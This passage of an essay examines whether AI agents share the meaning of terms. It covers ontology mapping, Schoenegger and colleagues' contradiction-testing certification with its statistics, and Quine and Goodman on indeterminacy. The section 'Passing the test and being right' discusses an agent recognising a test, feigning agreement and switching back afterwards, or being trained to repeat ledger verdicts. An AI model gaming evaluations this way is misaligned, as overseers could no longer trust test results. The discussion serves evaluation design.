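| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over exactly, so the agent should go to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. The second goal becomes ambiguous because its owner might have wanted either the square next to the right end or the third square from the left. The map assigns full value to one and half value to the other, but the agent's predictions could not show which the owner meant.

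De Blanc called his method ad hoc and acknowledged its limits. It works only for models with a finite set of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and movements stay the same. His search also got stuck on several inferior maps, and the published one is the best of ten runs. The method would be even harder to apply to a language model, which doesn't come with the list of states the program needs.

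The difficulty with the third square would remain even with a faster computer, and it would also affect the park rule. Suppose A used to divide everything on wheels into vehicles and things that people push, and its new model adds a third category for machines that travel with nobody on board. According to the map, a delivery robot might behave 60% like a vehicle and 40% like a pram. These percentages describe how well the old categories predict the robot's movements. The ban was meant to protect people and quiet, and whoever wrote it had never decided how much a slow, silent robot matters.

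De Blanc's agent changes models at a known point, but a learned system may reorganise its categories too gradually for anyone to notice. In OpenCoder, an indented "for" and one at the start of a line are separate tokens with unrelated starting representations. At Wilam's first checkpoint, the overlap between their carriers was 44% of the maximum his measurement allows. By the last it was 59%, so the network was slowly coming to treat the two tokens as one. If someone had tied a rule to the indented "for", there would have been no obvious point in training at which to translate it.

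## Can agents be tested for shared meaning?

Two agents can share an identifier and a definition and still decide cases differently, so comparing their decisions is a more direct test of shared meaning. In their review of agent protocols, Yuan and colleagues rely on texts to keep meanings aligned: shared vocabularies, stable concept identifiers and versioned mappings between agents' terms. Schoenegger and colleagues propose testing two agents on the same cases, one term at a time. Terms on which the agents rarely contradict each other go into a certified vocabulary, and the agents use only those terms when agreement matters.

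### How a term passes

To test A and B on ex:Vehicle, someone would take these steps:

1. Collect "events", which are cases that both agents can inspect, such as photographs of arrivals at the gate, and give each event a permanent identifier.
2. Ask each agent whether the term applies to each event. The agent can assent, dissent or stay neutral.
3. Record every verdict in a public ledger that nobody can secretly alter.
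4. Count the events that both agents decided (k) and the contradictions among them (c), where one agent assented and the other dissented.
5. Calculate an upper bound u on the true contradiction rate. The term passes if u is no higher than a limit τ and the agents decided enough of the same events.

The identifiers here name cases as well as terms. Without them, A and B might disagree only because they had looked at different scooters. Identifiers work well here because an event is a stored record, so an outsider can use its identifier, like a web address, to fetch the photograph and redo the calculation.

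The test does not depend on what happens inside the agents. The similarity measures did not detect the disagreement between networks C and D, but the two would give contradictory answers as soon as a tester showed them an e-scooter.

### The linguist and the rabbit

The method comes from Quine, who in 1960 imagined a linguist trying to learn a language nobody had translated. In the version told in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, a rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses this means "Lo, a rabbit", then asks "Gavagai?" when other animals appear and notes whether the speaker agrees. Quine defined a sentence's "stimulus meaning" as the range of stimulations that would prompt assent to it, together with the range that would prompt dissent.

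Quine used "stimulations" to mean what happens at the eyes and ears, and this definition caused him trouble for decades, as Kemp (2022) recounts in *Observation Sentences Revisited*. No two people have the same arrangement of nerve endings, so the linguist and the speaker can't strictly receive the same stimulation from the same rabbit. Quine's student Donald Davidson preferred to start from the rabbit itself. Schoenegger and colleagues also avoid the difficulty by defining stimulus meaning over public events. The difficulty would return if a single identifier covered a photograph for A and a written description for B.

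### Fifty-two events

The observed contradiction rate, p̂ = c/k, comes from a sample and may be lower than the true rate. Schoenegger and colleagues therefore use an upper bound that goes back to a 1927 paper by Edwin Wilson:

u = [p̂ + z²/2k + z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k).

At a 95% confidence level, z is 1.645. A and B contradicted each other on three of their ten objects, so p̂ is 0.3 and u is 56%, but a sample of ten is far too small to show much.

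With no contradictions, the formula reduces to z²/(k + z²), and 52 events are enough to bring u below 5%. One contradiction raises the requirement to 87 events, and two raise it to 118.

Schoenegger and colleagues state as a theorem that when a term passes at 95% confidence, there is at least a 95% probability that its true contradiction rate is within the limit. This is only approximately right. Two agents who contradict each other just over 5% of the time should pass no more than 5% of the time, but their chance of getting through 52 events without a contradiction is 0.95^52, or about 7%.

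Statisticians know this weakness of Wilson's bound. Liu and Kott, in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, found that one-sided versions are systematically biased. When the true rate is low, the upper bound's coverage is mostly above the stated confidence level, but it can fall below that level at some rates. The exact Clopper-Pearson bound's coverage never falls below the stated level in a simple random sample, but the method needs more data, an increase that Thulin (2013) measured in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*. With no contradictions, the exact method requires (1 − τ)^k to be at most 0.05.

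| Limit on contradictions | Events needed (Wilson) | Chance of passing with a true rate at the limit | Events needed (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 9% | 14 |
| 5% | 52 | 7% | 59 |
| 2% | 133 | 7% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 2,703 | 7% | 2,995 |

Seven more events would repair the 5% test, so there is little reason not to use the exact bound.

The theorem has another problem, which the exact bound doesn't solve. A confidence level limits how often a bad term passes, but it doesn't limit the share of passing terms that are bad. Suppose testers try 1,000 terms, and for each term the agents contradict each other just over 5% of the time. About 70 terms would pass the 52-event test, and all of them would be wrongly certified.

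Schoenegger and colleagues suggest limits of 2% to 5% where safety is critical and 10% to 20% for exploratory work. A stricter limit leaves fewer terms to work with. In the park, even a 5% limit could allow 50 contradictory decisions per 1,000 arrivals, while a 0.1% limit would require thousands of test events for each term.

### Six colours and six labels

The main evidence comes from simulations in which two artificial agents applied six colour terms. Each run had 1,000 events, 400 for testing the terms and 600 for measuring the result. To imitate the inconsistency of real models, the researchers made 5% of all verdicts neutral and reversed 1% of the rest. The limit was 5%.

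| Difference between the agents | Contradictions, all terms | Contradictions, certified terms | Average number of terms certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Moderate, on some terms | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Random policies | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

The remaining 2% disagreement is about what the noise alone would produce. If each agent reverses 1% of its verdicts at random, two agents with identical policies will still contradict each other about 2% of the time. Certification therefore removed nearly all the disagreement that came from different policies.

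It also removed a lot of usable vocabulary. In the noise-only runs the agents had the same policy, yet on average more than two of the six terms failed, probably because a few chance contradictions are enough to fail a term in a small sample. With random policies, 95 of the 100 runs certified no terms, so the 1.8% applies only to the other five. Schoenegger and colleagues rightly regard an empty vocabulary as the correct warning in that situation, but it doesn't help two agents that have to work together.

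They also tried the method on real language models. They fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, on 150 content-moderation examples each, with different mixtures of labels so that the copies would diverge. They then tested six terms ("harmful", "misleading", "sensitive", "spam", "benign" and "escalate") on 120 events, with a 6% limit on contradictions. Only "benign" (no contradictions) and "sensitive" (2%) passed. On 50 new events, the contradiction rate was 5.3% across all six terms and 2.6% across the two that had passed.

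This evidence is thin because two terms and 50 events allow at most 100 comparisons, so the 2.6% probably represents one or two contradictions. The agents also lost the words a moderator most needs, and a moderation system can't work with only "benign" and "sensitive".

Some of the four terms that failed may have had acceptable true contradiction rates. The average rate for all six terms was below the 6% limit on the new events. To pass at 95% confidence, a term can have at most two contradictions in 120 events, so a term with an acceptable true rate of 4% would fail about 86% of the time. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that rarely used terms may fail for lack of data. A larger test would have shown which of the four terms the agents understood differently.

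### Retesting and renegotiation

A certificate can go out of date when either the agents or the cases change. Before the scooter rental company opened, A and B contradicted each other on 1% of arrivals. They would have had a 59% chance of getting through 52 random arrivals without a contradiction, and a certificate would have been correct. Once a fifth of arrivals were e-scooters, it would have been wrong, although neither agent had changed.

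Schoenegger and colleagues would therefore repeat the test periodically on recent events and withdraw any term that fails. If a fifth of arrivals were on e-scooters, A and B would have less than one chance in 100,000 of passing again. But both agents would keep using the old certificate until somebody ran the new test.

In another simulation, the researchers changed how one agent used a term in round 10 of 50. When they did not retest the certified vocabulary, the average contradiction rate within it rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. This was still below the 5% limit, but the limit applies to each term separately, and one term's rate was much higher. Retesting found and removed that term. The contradiction rate returned to about 2%, and the vocabulary shrank from an average of 4.4 terms to 3.5.

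Schoenegger and colleagues propose recovering a lost term through renegotiation. The agent that has given more definite verdicts on the term counts as more "entrenched". The other agent adopts its usage, and both retake the test on new events. In the simulation, this raised the average vocabulary back to 4.0 terms.

They describe this proposal as a sketch, and it has gaps. An agent may have given more verdicts because it is older or more careless, not because it is right. If A were more entrenched, B would have to start turning e-scooters away, whatever the parks department wanted. Changing an agent's usage is also easy in a simulation, but a language model would need new instructions or more training, which could alter its use of other terms. Testers would also have to limit the number of attempts. A term just over the 5% limit has a 7% chance of passing each time, so it would pass at least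 once in ten attempts about half the time.

### Tanks, silences and third agents

A small random sample will usually miss rare cases. One arrival in 1,000 is a tank on a plinth, so a random sample of 52 arrivals has about a 5% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, testers would need about 3,000 arrivals.

The testers could deliberately include tanks and delivery robots. According to Liu and Kott, auditors of insurance claims do something similar when they divide claims into groups and sample each group at its own rate. The testers would have to weight the results by how common each group is. The simple formula no longer applies to such a sample, and even the exact method can lose its guarantee. This would still be a better test for the park than 52 photographs of cars, but it can only include rare cases that someone has thought of.

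Neutral verdicts create a less obvious gap. The researchers count a contradiction only when both agents decide, and they measure coverage as the number of events both agents decide divided by the number at least one decides. Events on which both stay neutral therefore affect neither measure. If A and B stayed neutral on everything difficult, they could earn a certificate for "vehicle" by agreeing about cars and prams, even though they would have to decide about the scooter at the gate.

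Neutral verdicts also make it risky to extend the results to a third agent. The risk is limited if all agents must decide every event. Suppose A and B contradict each other on 5% of events, and so do B and a new agent, E. Then A and E can contradict each other on at most 10%, because B must contradict one of them whenever they differ.

Now suppose B can stay neutral. A and E decide all 1,000 events and contradict each other on 900 of them. B decides only the other 100 and agrees with both A and E on those. B's coverage with each is 10%, the minimum that Schoenegger and colleagues set in their simulations. A would therefore pass with B, and B would pass with E, even though A and E contradict each other on most events.

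Testers therefore need to compare every pair. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, but each agent has to judge each event only once, and a program can then compare the judgments. *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026) uses a table of this type for a population of agents that attach words to things. It records each agent's confidence in each word and calculates an agreement score for each pair of agents and averages for the whole population. The pair scores are worth keeping because an average can be high even if one agent disagrees with all the others. A larger group will also share fewer certified terms, since each new agent can only remove terms from the common list.

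Testing agents on single words doesn't show that they agree on phrases built from those words. Schoenegger and colleagues note that two agents could pass tests on "high" and "risk" and still disagree about "high-risk". Testers could add "high-risk" as a separate term, but they can't do this for every phrase in a rulebook. The chance of a contradiction also grows with the number of terms a decision depends on. If a decision depends on ten terms, each with an independent 5% chance of contradiction, the agents will contradict each other on at least one term in about 40% of cases.

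A word such as "sensitive" can also mean different things in medicine and in politics. The term can still pass the test if both agents make the same distinction, but it should fail if only one does, provided the test includes events from both fields.

### Passing the test and being right

Schoenegger and colleagues assume that agents answer honestly during the test. They argue that a dishonest agent would have to recognise the test, foresee the effect of its answers, keep up the pretence across many events and later switch back, which they think is probably beyond current systems. Their argument seems too reassuring for the models of late 2026. An agent could also behave differently outside the test without planning to, for example because the test photographs are sharp and the ones from the gate are blurred.

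Because the ledger is public, a developer could train a new agent to repeat the recorded verdicts. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest random timing and secret test events as safeguards. The parks department could also draw its events from ordinary arrivals, so that nothing distinguishes the test from normal work.

Even honest agents can agree and both be wrong. If A and B both admit bulldozers, "vehicle" can pass with a perfect score. To catch such errors, staff at the parks department, which owns the rule, would judge the same events, and testers would compare each agent's decisions with theirs. If each agent contradicts the staff on at most 2.5% of arrivals and everybody decides every case, the agents can contradict each other on at most 5%. With no contradictions, the exact method needs 119 events to establish the 2.5% limit for each agent. If staff disagree among themselves, as the people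 who labelled Cisco's piracy requests did, the department knows that it has to clarify its rule.

### Rabbit parts and grue

Quine thought his linguist could never determine what "gavagai" refers to. One linguist might translate it as "rabbit" and another as "undetached rabbit part". The speaker's answers would fit both translations, because whenever a rabbit is present, so is an undetached part of one. Likewise, B might use ex:Vehicle for undetached parts of vehicles and still ban the same arrivals as A.

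The difference could matter if the park charged $5 per vehicle and B counted four wheels and a bonnet separately. A tester could find this out by asking how many vehicles had arrived. Quine would reply that a linguist can also adjust the translation of "how many" and "the same" so that the odd translation still fits all the answers. In a passage reprinted in *Materials for indeterminacy of translation* (2017), a course handout, he wrote that two rival translation manuals might be "indistinguishable in terms of any native behavior", and he concluded that there is no fact about which is correct. Whatever this means for philosophy, a difference that could never affect any behaviour can't affect who gets into the park.

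Behaviour that nobody has tested yet is a more serious problem. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated it with an invented word, "grue". If we set the cutoff at the end of 2030, an object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before then, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two predict different colours for emeralds first examined in 2031.

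Whether "grue" or "green" looks artificial depends on the language one starts from. The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but Goodman also defined "bleen", which swaps the two colours, and people who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green". His solution was to prefer words that people have often used in successful predictions, which he called better entrenched. By this test "green" is preferable to "grue", which has no such record.

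B's use of "vehicle" might be like "grue". It could match A's for every event in the ledger and differ for every later event, and no number of past verdicts can rule this out. Kripke's "quus" example raises a similar problem for sums that nobody has done yet.

For familiar objects, this is not a practical worry. If A and B have agreed about 52 cars, they will almost certainly agree about the next one. Quine eventually attributed people's continuing agreement to a "preestablished harmony". As Kemp describes it, natural selection gave people similar standards of what resembles what, because those who expected the right things were more likely to survive. Language models didn't evolve together, but they learn from much of the same text, and different networks tend to agree to some extent on which things are similar.

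The worry matters in practice when there is a known reason for an agent's behaviour to change. If a conference had tested Claude Opus as a reviewer in February 2026 and still relied on that test after switching to September's version, it would have received much harsher verdicts from a model with the same name. Testing again after each update deals with this. If an agent behaves well only when it recognises a test, its behaviour will change when the test ends, and hidden tests offer some protection. Neither precaution helps when the first delivery robot reaches the gate. How A and B treated cars is little guide to how they will treat the robot, so someone has to test both of them on it.
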